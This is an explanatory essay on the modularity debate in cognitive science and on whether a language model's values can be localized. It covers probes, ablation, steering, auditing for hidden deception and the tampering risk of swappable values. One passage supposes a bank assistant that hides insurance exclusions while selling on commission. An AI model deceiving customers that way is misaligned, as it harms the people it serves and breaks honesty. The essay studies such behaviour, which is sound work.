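# Modular and general-purpose minds, and whether an AI's values can be localized

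## What would it mean for a mind's values to be in one place?

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that do separate jobs and can change or fail separately. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about how modular the human mind is. A related question about AI is whether a system's goals and values sit in a part that a person could find, inspect and alter, or are spread through the same machinery that does its reasoning and stores its facts.

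A classical chess program is at the tidy end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed scoring each position with a formula that, in a shortened notation, begins

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3b + 3n + p − …

Each letter is White's lead over Black in one kind of piece: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, b for bishops, n for knights and p for pawns. Further terms cover weak pawns and mobility. A separate procedure looks ahead through possible moves and replies, applies the formula to the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best score against the best defence. Anyone can see in the formula that a queen counts for nine pawns, and anyone can change that. If the 9 were replaced with a 2, the same look-ahead would give up queens for less valuable pieces, and if every sign were reversed, it would pick moves that tend to lose. Although most of the numbers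 are estimates of what tends to win, and only the 200 for the king, which stands in for checkmate, resembles a goal in itself, the formula contains all of the program's preferences in a line or two.

Stockfish, a free chess engine, long divided the work this way, with an evaluation that experts wrote by hand using chess concepts. In August 2020 its developers added an alternative, a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explained how users could turn it on by changing a setting and supplying a file, and reported a gain of more than 80 points on the Elo rating scale. Five releases later the developers deleted the handwritten evaluation, which *Remove classical evaluation* put at roughly a quarter of the code. The evaluation was still a separate part that somebody could swap, but nobody could open it any longer and find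 a number like the 9 for a queen.

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no line of code or file that holds its values. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and the same numbers produce its grammar, its knowledge of French history and whatever honesty it has. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training might still have concentrated honesty in a small part of the model without anybody planning it.

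### Modules, values and goals

A module is a part of a mind or network that does one kind of job and can break, or change, largely on its own. Some brain lesions, for example, destroy the ability to recognise faces but leave other abilities intact. Some authors require much more of a module, especially the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his nine marks of a module. It also gives a useful strict sense of location, in which a system is strongly localized if it occupies a fairly circumscribed stretch of circuitry that serves nothing else. The second condition matters because a small patch of brain may do several jobs.

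Domain-general machinery works across many subjects. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a single faculty of judgment that applies to mathematics, politics and music, and contrasts it with the separate faculties for music and mathematics that Franz Joseph Gall proposed around 1800. A part that held values would be an odd mixture of the two, because it would have to be separate but used nearly everywhere. Shannon's formula, for example, is a module, but the program uses it at every move of every game. Honesty likewise bears on both tax advice and medical advice.

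A value is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others, and a goal is a value directed at a particular outcome, such as winning a particular game. This definition follows a philosophical tradition that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, illustrate with Robert Stalnaker's account of desire, on which a person who desires something is disposed to do whatever would probably produce it if their beliefs were true. Rival accounts require particular representations inside the head. The dispositional account suits an inquiry into where values are located because it leaves the location open, whereas defining values as inner items would assume part of the answer. It also requires few assumptions about language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) stresses that researchers still dispute which drives, if any, to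 attribute to these models, but one can ask what makes a model reliably pick honest answers over convenient ones without settling that dispute.

A value is more than a habit. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as states that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world to direct behaviour. Psychologists test for this by spoiling or moving a reward. Suppose a rat has learned to run to one corner of a maze for water, and the experimenter then moves the water. A rat with a goal will stop running to the old corner, while a rat with only a habit will keep going. We could test honesty in a similar way by telling an assistant that its user is sure to misread a technically true sentence. An assistant that avoids false sentences by rote will use the sentence anyway, while one that aims to leave people with true beliefs will reword it.

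### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training sets. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Alpaca-7B, an older model that Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used for an experiment on truthfulness, has a typical layout. It turns each word or word fragment into a list of 4,096 activations and passes the list through 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, small units that bring in information from other positions in the text, and then a further block that transforms the list at each position separately. Every unit adds its output to the running list:

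new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the block

Each layer therefore works on a sum that includes every earlier layer's output. This makes it hard to locate anything, because the same 4,096 numbers carry both the information used for honesty and the information used for grammar.

Barez and colleagues explain that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of activations. The more closely the current activations match the pattern, the more strongly the property it represents (honesty, cruelty, being about Paris) is present. Only 4,096 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another in a space with 4,096 dimensions, but far more can be nearly at right angles, which may be how networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Directions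 are only an approximation, because some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces or across several interacting groups of directions.

Researchers work on these parts with a handful of tools:

- A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. One feeds the model honest and dishonest answers, records the activations, and fits the probe to tell the two sets apart.
- Ablation switches off a component, or removes a direction by subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along it.
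- Steering adds a direction while the model runs. A common recipe takes the average activations on honest answers, subtracts the average on dishonest ones, and multiplies the difference by a chosen strength.
- Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, which steering leaves alone.

### Four tests

Saying that a value is "in" some part of a mind can mean several things, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Four tests distinguish them.

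1. Reading: can an observer tell from the part whether the value is there?
2. Change: does altering the part alter the behaviour that expresses the value?
3. Side effects: does the part do little else, so that altering it leaves other abilities and values alone?
4. Durability: does the change last, and does it hold in situations unlike those in which somebody made it?

Shannon's formula passes all of them. For trained networks, Barez and colleagues propose measures that correspond closely to the tests for change and side effects. Let M be a score for some behaviour, averaged over many inputs. Then

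necessity = 1 − (M with the part ablated ÷ M with the part intact)

specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour ÷ total size of the effects on the target and a set of other behaviours

A part that carried only honesty would score near 1 on both. The survey adds a measure of sufficiency, which tests whether the part alone can sustain the behaviour. This is too strict for a value, since no component will give honest answers without machinery for language. The survey's measure of stability tests whether a finding holds across new random seeds and rephrased inputs, which is a weaker requirement than durability. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's idea of character to language models, comes closer to durability in proposing that a value-like disposition should hold across surface variation and persist when there is no immediate sign of approval.

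Suppose a bank's assistant honestly answers 90 of 100 questions that tempt it towards a convenient lie. Researchers train a probe on a middle layer, and it distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones 97 per cent of the time, which clearly passes the reading test. When they ablate the direction the probe uses, the assistant still answers 89 questions honestly, so necessity is about 0.01. They then ablate every attention head in that layer. Honest answers fall to 45, but the assistant's arithmetic score also drops from 80 to 50 and its summarising score from 85 to 55, so specificity is 45 ÷ (45 + 30 + 30), or about 0.43. When they steer the assistant towards honesty, it answers 98 of the 100 questions honestly. But when the bank has it sell insurance on commission with the steering still on, it hides the policy's exclusions just as it did before. The probe's accuracy was not enough to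 show that the researchers had found the assistant's honesty.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) states the standard view that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it. A probe can mislead in this way because the information is left over from earlier processing, or because the probe detects something that merely correlates with honesty, such as the length of the answer. A failed ablation isn't conclusive either, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

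Experiments show that passing the change test can mislead too. Wang and Veitch used probes to pick the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best separated truthful from untruthful answers, then searched for the best possible edit at those heads. The edited model was about as truthful and informative as one they had fine-tuned without confining the changes to particular heads. But the best edits at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, so the success of the first edit is not good evidence that truthfulness is located in the heads the probes picked. When they edited 24 single heads one at a time, five of the edits did as well as the wider fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had stood out on the probes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that a successful edit does not show that the edited component was necessary, or the best place to intervene.

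### Knowing what honesty is and being moved by it

A network can also contain honesty as knowledge. A con artist needs to know well what honest people say and how they say it. A language model that writes a convincing liar into a novel has to track which of the character's statements are false. An honest model and a dishonest one may therefore represent honesty equally well, and a probe could detect that representation equally well in both.

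Philosophers distinguish beliefs, which are meant to fit the world, from desires, which are meant to make the world fit them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature in the belief-like way. The state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A fact-checking model could have an internal state that tracks lies and meets all four conditions, yet have no tendency to tell the truth itself.

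This complicates the change test. If an edit damages the state that tracks falsehood, an assistant may say more false things simply because it can no longer tell which they are. Its honesty score would fall even though its values hadn't changed. To show that an edit has changed the value itself, one has to show that the assistant still recognises lies, for instance in someone else's text, but now tells them anyway.

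### Localized, separable, entangled

A value is localized if a small, identifiable part of the mind carries it and does little else. A value that isn't localized may still be separable, meaning that some operation can change it and leave nearly everything else alone. For example, every instant of a sound recording carries the bass and the voice together, yet a filter can remove most of the bass. A value spread across thousands of neurons could be separable in the same way.

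An entangled value can't be changed without changing others, just as speeding up a record to raise its pitch also raises its tempo. Where values correspond to directions, the angle between two directions determines how entangled they are within a layer. If u and v are directions of length one, adding α times u shifts the reading along v by α times the cosine of the angle between them. At right angles the shift is zero. With a cosine of 0.1, a push of 10 towards honesty moves politeness by 1, and with a cosine of 0.8, by 8. Later layers can mix what an earlier layer kept apart, so right angles in one layer don't guarantee that the values stay separate. A value may also look entangled only because nobody has yet found the right operation, since audio software can now change pitch without changing tempo.

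### What turns on the answer

Whether a model's values are localized matters most immediately for auditing. An auditor who can only question a model may catch it deceiving, but no number of honest answers proves that it never would. Barez and colleagues therefore list detecting hidden intentions and proving that a capability is absent among the tasks that call for examining a model's internals. That examination could concentrate on one part of the model if its values were localized, but if they were entangled with everything else, an auditor might have to understand most of the network before vouching for any of them.

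Whether a value is in one place also matters for correcting it. Developers who discover that a model favours flattery over truth would want to fix only that. If the value is entangled, the fix may make the model less capable or shift values that nobody meant to change. Knowing the value's location would help less than one might hope, since Barez and colleagues caution that confirming a mechanism's causal role does not automatically give researchers reliable control over the behaviour.

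If a model's values were in one place, they would be easy for its developer to correct and for anyone else with the weights to tamper with. Stockfish's users could change how the engine evaluated a position by setting it to load a different file. If an assistant were built the same way, a thief or a government could replace its loyalties in an afternoon and keep all of its competence. A model with entangled values would be harder to subvert this way, but also harder for its developer to correct.

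## What was the massive modularity debate about?

Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) revived the idea, discredited along with phrenology, that the mind runs on many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. Fodor believed this was true of seeing, hearing and understanding speech, but denied that it was true of thinking. In the 1990s evolutionary psychologists, who explain the mind's workings as products of natural selection, applied his term "module" to thinking as well. Their thesis that the mind consists wholly or mostly of modules, including the parts that reason, plan and decide, became known as massive modularity. It bears directly on where values are located, because values guide planning and deciding.

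### Fodor's nine marks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that Fodor thought typical of a module:

1. Domain specificity: it handles a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or sentences.
2. Mandatory operation: it runs whenever suitable input arrives. An English speaker can't hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: the rest of the mind receives its results but not its intermediate steps.
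4. Speed: it takes about half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it works, it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: it delivers simple classifications such as "dog" or "chair", and not theoretical ones such as "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: it has its own circuitry in the brain.
8. Characteristic breakdowns: damage to it produces specific, recognisable deficits.
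9. Characteristic development: it matures at a set pace and in a set order, as when children produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine features to an appreciable degree, though he treated encapsulation as more or less essential.

The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed ones. The line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer, even to a viewer who has measured both and knows they are equal, because the visual system has no access to that knowledge.

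Encapsulation is easy to confuse with domain specificity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that domain specificity limits the inputs a system can process, whereas encapsulation limits what other information it can consult once it has started. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* gives the example of a device that recognises words, which takes the sounds of speech as input and can consult only a mental dictionary.

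Several of the other marks follow fairly naturally from encapsulation. A system that draws on little information can work fast, and one that can't use information about what a person wants will run whether or not the person wants it to. Fodor also thought encapsulation made modules good objects of study, since a system that uses nothing from the rest of the mind should behave much the same when isolated from it.

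An encapsulated system can still learn. Some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, and Western adults are more susceptible to it than adults elsewhere. So what people see while growing up probably shapes their visual system. But people who see the illusion still see it right after measuring the lines with a ruler and finding them equal.

### Why Fodor thought reasoning was different

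Perception passes its results to what Fodor called central systems, which form beliefs and decide what to do. His argument that these are not modules, slightly condensed, is this:

1. Central systems settle what a person believes.
2. Settling what to believe is an isotropic and Quinean process.
3. No encapsulated system can carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
4. So no encapsulated system can settle what a person believes.
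5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So central systems are not modules.

Fodor used "isotropic" to mean that anything a person knows may turn out to bear on anything else. Suppose a woman hears scratching above her bedroom and wonders whether squirrels have got into the attic. It may matter that her neighbour felled an oak last week, and so may the time the heating goes off, since cooling pipes make noises too. She could not have listed the relevant facts in advance. "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, means that the support for a belief depends on features of the whole body of beliefs, such as its simplicity. If a hole in the roof would explain a draught and a damp patch as well as the scratching, that counts in favour of squirrels, but she can see this only by considering many of her beliefs together.

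Fodor's main reason for thinking that belief works this way was an analogy with science, where botany might in principle constrain astronomy. Pinker (2005), a psychologist on the other side of the debate, objected that what scientists have achieved together over millennia is a poor model of common sense. That is a fair objection to the analogy, but the argument needs only that ordinary people, like the woman in the bedroom, can draw on facts from unexpected subjects. Pinker's point does more to show that whatever forms people's beliefs doesn't have to find everything relevant, since people often fail to think of the heating.

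Fodor was pessimistic about what this meant for psychology. He proposed a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", according to which the more global a process is, the less anybody understands it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the only attractive way to resist his argument is to deny that a module has to be encapsulated. Most defenders of massive modularity eventually did so.

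### Specialists for everything

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, compared the mind to a confederation of hundreds or thousands of dedicated computers, each designed for a problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced. *Massive Modularity* (Villena, 2023) sets out their reasoning. When two problems call for different solutions, one general solution will do worse than two specialized ones. Our ancestors had to find food, choose mates, avoid predators and catch cheats, and these problems have little in common. Natural selection should therefore have given us many specialized mechanisms.

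In 1994 the anthropologist Sperber went further, proposing that the mind was modular "through and through", with some modules no bigger than a single concept. He recalls that even Tooby, whom he calls an "archmodularist", gently warned him against going too far.

Woodward and Cowie reply in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules* that selection favours specialists only in some conditions. Early humans seem to have lived through unstable climates and changing social circumstances, in which learning new information quickly would have been very useful. The mind could also be something between a collection of specialists and a single all-purpose intelligence. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels contrasts massive modularity with a library model of the mind, in which general-purpose devices draw on stores of specialized knowledge. On this model, people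 could be expert at spotting cheats without having a separate device for it, just as one cook can follow both French and Thai recipes.

### Carruthers's three arguments

The philosopher Peter Carruthers gave massive modularity its fullest defence in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006). His argument from design starts from biology in general:

1. Natural selection designs living systems and constructs them in small steps.
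2. Complex systems with that kind of history need to be modular throughout, with parts that can change separately.
3. The human mind is a living system, and a complex one.
4. So the human mind is probably modular throughout.

One argument for massive modularity, which goes back to Herbert Simon's work on complex systems, is that improvement would be nearly impossible if every change to one part upset all the others. Woodward and Cowie object that organisms often have parts that can't change separately. Having two lungs, for instance, depends on the same developmental machinery that makes the body symmetrical, so evolution could not easily alter the number of lungs alone. Brain regions also seem to grow together, which makes it hard for selection to enlarge just one.

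They add that selection usually adapts old parts to new jobs. Feathers first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly, and the same genes control the development of a chicken's wings and its legs. One mechanism may therefore serve several functions, and one function, such as judging depth, may take several mechanisms. *Structural flaws* (2008) also points out a logical difficulty in the argument of *The Architecture of the Mind*. Even if a modular mind were the best design, it would not follow that this design evolved. The argument gives some reason to expect separable parts in the mind, but not throughout it.

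Carruthers never states his argument from animals in so many words, although he spends about a hundred pages on it. Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, reconstructs it as follows:

1. The minds of other animals consist wholly or mostly of modules.
2. Evolution built the human mind by extending an animal mind in small steps.
3. So the human mind, too, consists wholly or mostly of modules.

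Wilson grants that a single small step can't turn a massively modular mind into something else. But a lineage can lose any trait over enough small steps, and at least five million years of change separate us from the animals in question. Wilson also doubts the premise that animal minds are massively modular. Most of the research Carruthers cites shows that animal minds have a good deal of organization, which is a much weaker claim than that they consist of modules.

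The third argument is from computational tractability. A computation is tractable if a brain can finish it with the time, memory and energy it has.

1. The mind works by computation.
2. All of its computations must be tractable.
3. Only encapsulated systems can compute tractably.
4. So the mind consists entirely of encapsulated systems.
5. So the mind is probably massively modular.

Fodor called a system encapsulated if it can use no outside information while it works, but Carruthers requires only that it can't use all of it. Even with this weaker requirement, Samuels found a gap in the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports. A tractable system can't consult all the information there is, but it may still be able to consult any particular piece. A reader with access to a million library books can look in the catalogue and take down three. Simple rules about where to look and when to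 stop can therefore keep the work manageable without making any information off limits. Carruthers conceded in *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008) that such rules undermine one of the main arguments for massive modularity as philosophers usually understand it, and concluded that the notion of a module needed re-examining.

The last step is also a problem, because even if every module must be encapsulated in the weaker sense, it doesn't follow that everything encapsulated in that sense is a module.

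### How would so many specialists work together?

Fodor thought that a mind made only of specialists could not work, an objection called the input problem. Suppose a man sees a stranger holding out a hand. Some part of his mind has to send this input to the specialist in social exchange or the specialist in avoiding danger. To sort every kind of input, that part would have to be domain-general, so it could not be a specialist itself.

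The evolutionary psychologist Clark Barrett answered in 2005 with a comparison to enzymes. An enzyme drifts among thousands of kinds of molecule and binds to those that fit it, so nothing has to deliver the right molecule to it. Perceptual systems could likewise put their results into a common pool, where each specialist would respond to whatever matched its template. This removes the need for a sorter, but it works best where a simple template is enough. A face has a characteristic shape, but an exchange in which one person owes another something does not, so a good deal of interpretation would have to come before the matching.

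Carruthers himself raised the domain integration problem. People regularly have thoughts that cross domains. Someone who wonders whether to lend a ladder to a neighbour with a bad back is thinking about mechanics, bodies, another person's feelings and perhaps a favour owed. Whatever combines these would seem to be domain-general. In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, Carruthers assigns this job to language. A sentence can join concepts from any number of modules, and when people repeat it to themselves in inner speech, the modules receive it as new input and can work on it again. He also proposes a mechanism that uses loose analogies and past associations to produce new sentences to try out. Other philosophers doubt that language can do all this. Even if it can, the faculty that lets us think across domains is very unlike a device for recognising faces. In *Moderately massive modularity*,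 Carruthers accepts that the mind is massively "but by no means wholly" modular.

Defenders of massive modularity also have to explain how people notice that an odd fact is relevant if no module can consult everything they know. Sperber suggests that modules compete for the brain's limited resources. He imagines waking up to a wet street and inferring that it has rained. On the first of the month he shouldn't infer this, because the city washes the street that day. The date and the wet street together make the memory of the street-washing more salient, the modules that use that memory get more resources, and he never concludes that it rained. No overseer has to work this out. Sperber admits that this is only a vague line of investigation, but it does show that a system can respond to context even if none of its parts has access to all the information.

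### A shrinking definition

While these arguments went on, the definition of "module" was getting looser. Carruthers wrote in 2006 that massive modularity could not be even remotely plausible if "module" meant what Fodor meant by it. He first dropped the requirements of speed, shallow outputs, innateness and encapsulation. Later in the same book he also dropped domain specificity, automatic operation and the requirement that modules not share parts. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, two conditions remained: damage can impair a module while sparing other systems, and other systems cannot inspect its inner workings. By then, Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban had gone further and defined a module simply as a functionally specialized mechanism.

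In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, Carruthers proposes to examine the main arguments for massive modularity and define "module" to match them. This guarantees that the thesis fits the arguments, but it may no longer be the thesis that people found exciting. Wilson calls the result "Clayton's modularity", after a non-alcoholic drink advertised in Australia in the 1980s as the drink to have when you're not having a drink. Fodor complained that anything with its own box in a psychologist's flow diagram would now count as a module. Villena draws much the same conclusion about functional specialization, since every mechanism in the mind is probably specialized to some extent.

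The strict definition also has problems. Sperber finds encapsulation too easy to satisfy, because it is hard to think of any distinct mental device that could use all the information in the mind. He and Fodor disagree about a simple hypothetical device that takes any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p, then q" and adds the belief "q". It adds "q" even if the person has excellent evidence elsewhere that q is false. Sperber considers it a perfect module because, like a reflex, it ignores other information. Fodor says it isn't a module, because it works on beliefs about any subject.

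Woodward and Cowie accuse evolutionary psychologists of switching between definitions of "module", using evidence for modules in one sense to support claims about modules in another. For example, a patient who loses one ability and keeps the rest may show that two systems can fail separately, but that would not by itself show that either system is encapsulated or that it evolved to do its present job.

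### Were the two sides talking past each other?

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think the whole debate rests on a misunderstanding. They compare it to "Who's on First?", the Abbott and Costello routine in which one man keeps asking who is on first base and the other keeps saying yes, because the player's name is Who.

Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that the two sides describe the mind at different levels. The intentional level includes an "I" that notices things, holds beliefs and makes choices. The functional level has only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, with no "I" over and above them. The physical brain is a third level, below both. They place Fodor's modules at the intentional level, because they take encapsulation to mean being outside a central agent's reach. They place the modules of evolutionary psychology at the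 functional level, where the mind obviously consists of mechanisms with functions because that level contains nothing else. Each side therefore thinks the other is denying something obvious.

*Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024) replies that this misdescribes both camps. Many people on each side use "module" to mean a domain-specific mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby's examples include modules for recognizing faces, using tools and caring for children, and Barrett and Kurzban hold that specialization inevitably makes a mechanism domain-specific. A mechanism can be domain-specific whether or not there is a central agent, so the two sides can disagree about domain specificity without confusing levels.

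Whether every mechanism in the mind is domain-specific is an empirical question. Pietraszewski and Wertz regard massive modularity, properly understood, as a logical consequence of natural selection. Egeland points out that this could be true only of the bare claim that the mind consists of evolved mechanisms, and that nothing in Darwin's theory requires those mechanisms to be domain-specific. Theories that disagree about how domain-specific the mechanisms are can make different predictions, for instance about whether people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

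Egeland has the stronger argument here. He accepts that people have used "module" inconsistently and that some of them have confused levels, but there is still something to disagree about. Encapsulation may not even require a central agent. A phone app without permission to read the contacts list is encapsulated with respect to that list, though nobody thinks the phone contains an "I" that can read it.

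### What each sense of "module" implies for values

Fodor thought practical reasoning belonged to the central systems, along with belief. He also expected those systems not to divide neatly into brain regions, because there is little reason for circuits to specialize when every process can use all the available information. If he was right, a search for the place in the brain where a person weighs honesty against kindness would probably fail.

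His argument is about beliefs, though, and doesn't rule out separate sources for some desires. A shipwrecked sailor who knows that seawater will make him worse still feels thirsty when he looks at it, much as the lines still look unequal after we measure them. Thirst could come from an encapsulated system even if the decision not to drink could not. Honesty is a harder case because whether a remark will mislead someone can depend on almost anything the speaker knows about them, so an encapsulated system would often fail to detect that honesty was at stake.

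Carruthers's kind of mind has more room for separate values. In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind* he describes a simple planning module that some animals might have. It takes the strongest current desire, say for water, and searches for a belief about what would satisfy it, such as that going to the river would bring water. If the animal can go to the river now, it does. If not, the module looks for a step that would make going possible, and after a fixed number of steps without success it moves on to the next strongest desire. Carruthers counts this as a module, even though any belief can enter it, because it can do so little with what it receives. The desires come from other modules, each producing its own kind of motivation, so an animal that lost its module for thirst could still plan normally for food. This resembles Shannon's chess program, in which one can rewrite the scoring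 formula and keep the look-ahead.

Moral values are less neatly localized, even in Carruthers's own account. He proposes that people have modules for norms, which produce both the belief that one is obliged to do something and, usually, the desire to do it. Damage to such a module might take away both a person's grasp of what fairness requires and their wish to be fair. He also suggests that people may have an innate desire to do whatever they judge to be best, and that they make this judgment by reasoning in language, which draws on many modules. A woman who tells the truth because she has concluded that honesty is best would then have her motive in one part of her mind and her reasons spread over much of the rest. Sometimes the motive will be too weak, and she will lie while believing that she shouldn't. Carruthers thinks that explaining this kind of weakness of will counts in favour of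 his proposal.

If a module is only a functionally specialized mechanism, we could know that there is one for fairness and still know very little about where it is in the brain. Carruthers allows modules to be scattered across the brain and to share parts. A surgeon who found and altered every part of the fairness module could therefore also make the patient worse at recognising faces.

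## What does the evidence say about specialized and general machinery in the human mind?

There is evidence for both specialized and general machinery in the human mind. Some patients lose a single ability after brain damage and keep the rest, which suggests specialized machinery, because damage to general machinery should do broad harm. But people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on the rest, as we would expect if the mind runs on general machinery.

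### Losing one ability and keeping the others

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have trouble recognising faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists similar cases in which otherwise cognitively normal people lose colour vision, complex grammar or the ability to see motion. Psychologists call this pattern a dissociation and take it as a sign that the lost ability depends on its own part of the mind.

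A single dissociation is weak evidence for specialized machinery, because the lost ability may be the harder one. Telling two faces apart probably takes finer discrimination than telling a chair from a table, so mild damage to a general recognition system could show up in faces first. A second patient who can recognize faces but not objects makes this explanation unlikely, since the two tasks can't each be harder than the other. Psychologists call the pair a double dissociation.

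Specific deficits after brain damage don't settle whether the mind has modules. Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, cites work showing that local damage can cause such deficits even in systems without modules. He adds that some of the most famous patients have several problems, one of which is just more obvious than the rest. The fusiform face area also responds to cars and birds, and neuroscientists still dispute its function.

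### Language without reasoning, and reasoning without language

Language provides a stronger case for specialized machinery. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes a network of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that responds to spoken, written and signed sentences, and also when people produce sentences. The network responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of words, and more strongly to real words than to made-up ones like "blunker". The same areas barely respond while people do mathematics, reason logically, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

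Studies of patients fit this. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, have lost both words and grammar but can still solve mathematical problems and reason about causes. Some brain injuries and genetic disorders impair reasoning but leave language largely intact. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that the evidence from aphasia counts against several proposals about what language does for thought, including one Carruthers defends, that language joins thoughts from different domains.

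Some of the evidence is more mixed. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* describes a test in which patients had to discover the rule for sorting a pack of cards. Seventy per cent of the patients completed at least two of the six categories, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension did. Patients who had mainly lost grammar often did well. Reasoning therefore seems to be separable from grammar, but it is less clear whether it is also separable from understanding words.

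The language areas lie close to areas that serve reasoning, so one injury can easily damage both. Fedorenko and colleagues plausibly use this to explain why many patients lose both abilities. A patient who has lost comprehension but still reasons well is much harder to explain if reasoning depends on comprehension. These few patients are therefore stronger evidence than the many who lose both abilities, though they don't show that language never helps reasoning.

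The language network is specialized but spread over several regions. These regions do much the same work, so a small lesion in the network causes no severe or lasting loss. By contrast, planning the movements of speech and recognising speech sounds depend on small areas nearby. That is probably why the nineteenth-century neurologists Broca and Wernicke, who studied patients with brain damage, found those areas and missed the wider network. Removing one piece of a brain at a time and watching for deficits might miss it too.

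### Is there a specialist for catching cheats?

Evolutionary psychologists have looked for specialized machinery in reasoning itself, mostly with a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, T, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with some other number would break the rule. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* puts the usual success rate at around 10 per cent.

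Now suppose the rule is "If you borrow my car, then you have to fill up the tank", and each card shows whether a person borrowed the car on one side and whether they filled the tank on the other. Most people see at once that they should check the borrower and the person who didn't fill the tank. *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) reports that 65 to 80 per cent of people solve problems about such social contracts, in which somebody gets a benefit in return for meeting a requirement, compared with 5 to 30 per cent for abstract or descriptive rules. Familiarity doesn't explain the gap, since people do well with unfamiliar contracts and badly with familiar descriptive rules.

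But people reason just as well about precautions, such as "If you do a trapeze act, you must use a safety net", as they do about social contracts. One mechanism might therefore handle every rule about what people may or must do. Stone and colleagues tested this with R.M., who had been in a bicycle accident at 25. It had damaged the underside of his frontal lobes and the front of his temporal lobes, cutting off input to the amygdala on both sides. He solved 70 per cent of the precaution problems, about the same as healthy people, but only 39 per cent of the social contract problems, compared with 70 per cent for healthy people. Two other patients with extensive damage in overlapping areas did about equally well on both kinds of problem.

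The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that deficits in reasoning about social exchange don't occur alone, and R.M.'s case supports this. R.M. did worse than both comparison patients at noticing when somebody in a story had said something awkward, and at picking out words for mental states, such as "know" and "imagine". Healthy people also seem to use their understanding of other minds when they reason about social exchange. Ermer, Guerin and colleagues, in *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, found that this reasoning engages brain areas involved in understanding other minds, while reasoning about precautions does not.

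R.M. may therefore have lost something broader than a cheat detector, perhaps a grasp of what people want from one another. His results still count against the view that one mechanism handles all rules of this kind. But he is a single patient, and Stone and colleagues had no patient with the opposite pattern.

### A network for whatever is difficult

The neuroscientist John Duncan has argued that the brain has a general-purpose system, the multiple-demand network. This set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes becomes active during many kinds of demanding tasks, including mathematics, logic and remembering locations. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that neurons in the corresponding regions of monkeys' brains change what they respond to depending on what the current step of a task requires.

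Duncan links the multiple-demand network to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems when earlier learning is little help. Psychologists measure this ability with puzzles such as finding the missing piece in a pattern of shapes. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients with brain lesions. They used scans of healthy people to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to the multiple-demand network or to the language network. They then measured the damage to each network by adding up its probabilities across each patient's lesion.

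Woolgar and colleagues found that patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30, compared with 0.04 for damage to the language network. The pattern reversed on a task that required patients to produce words beginning with a given letter, once the researchers adjusted for general ability. This looks like a double dissociation between a general system and a specialized one. But a correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation between patients. The researchers also excluded anyone with overt aphasia, so their study provides little evidence about reasoning after a severe loss of language.

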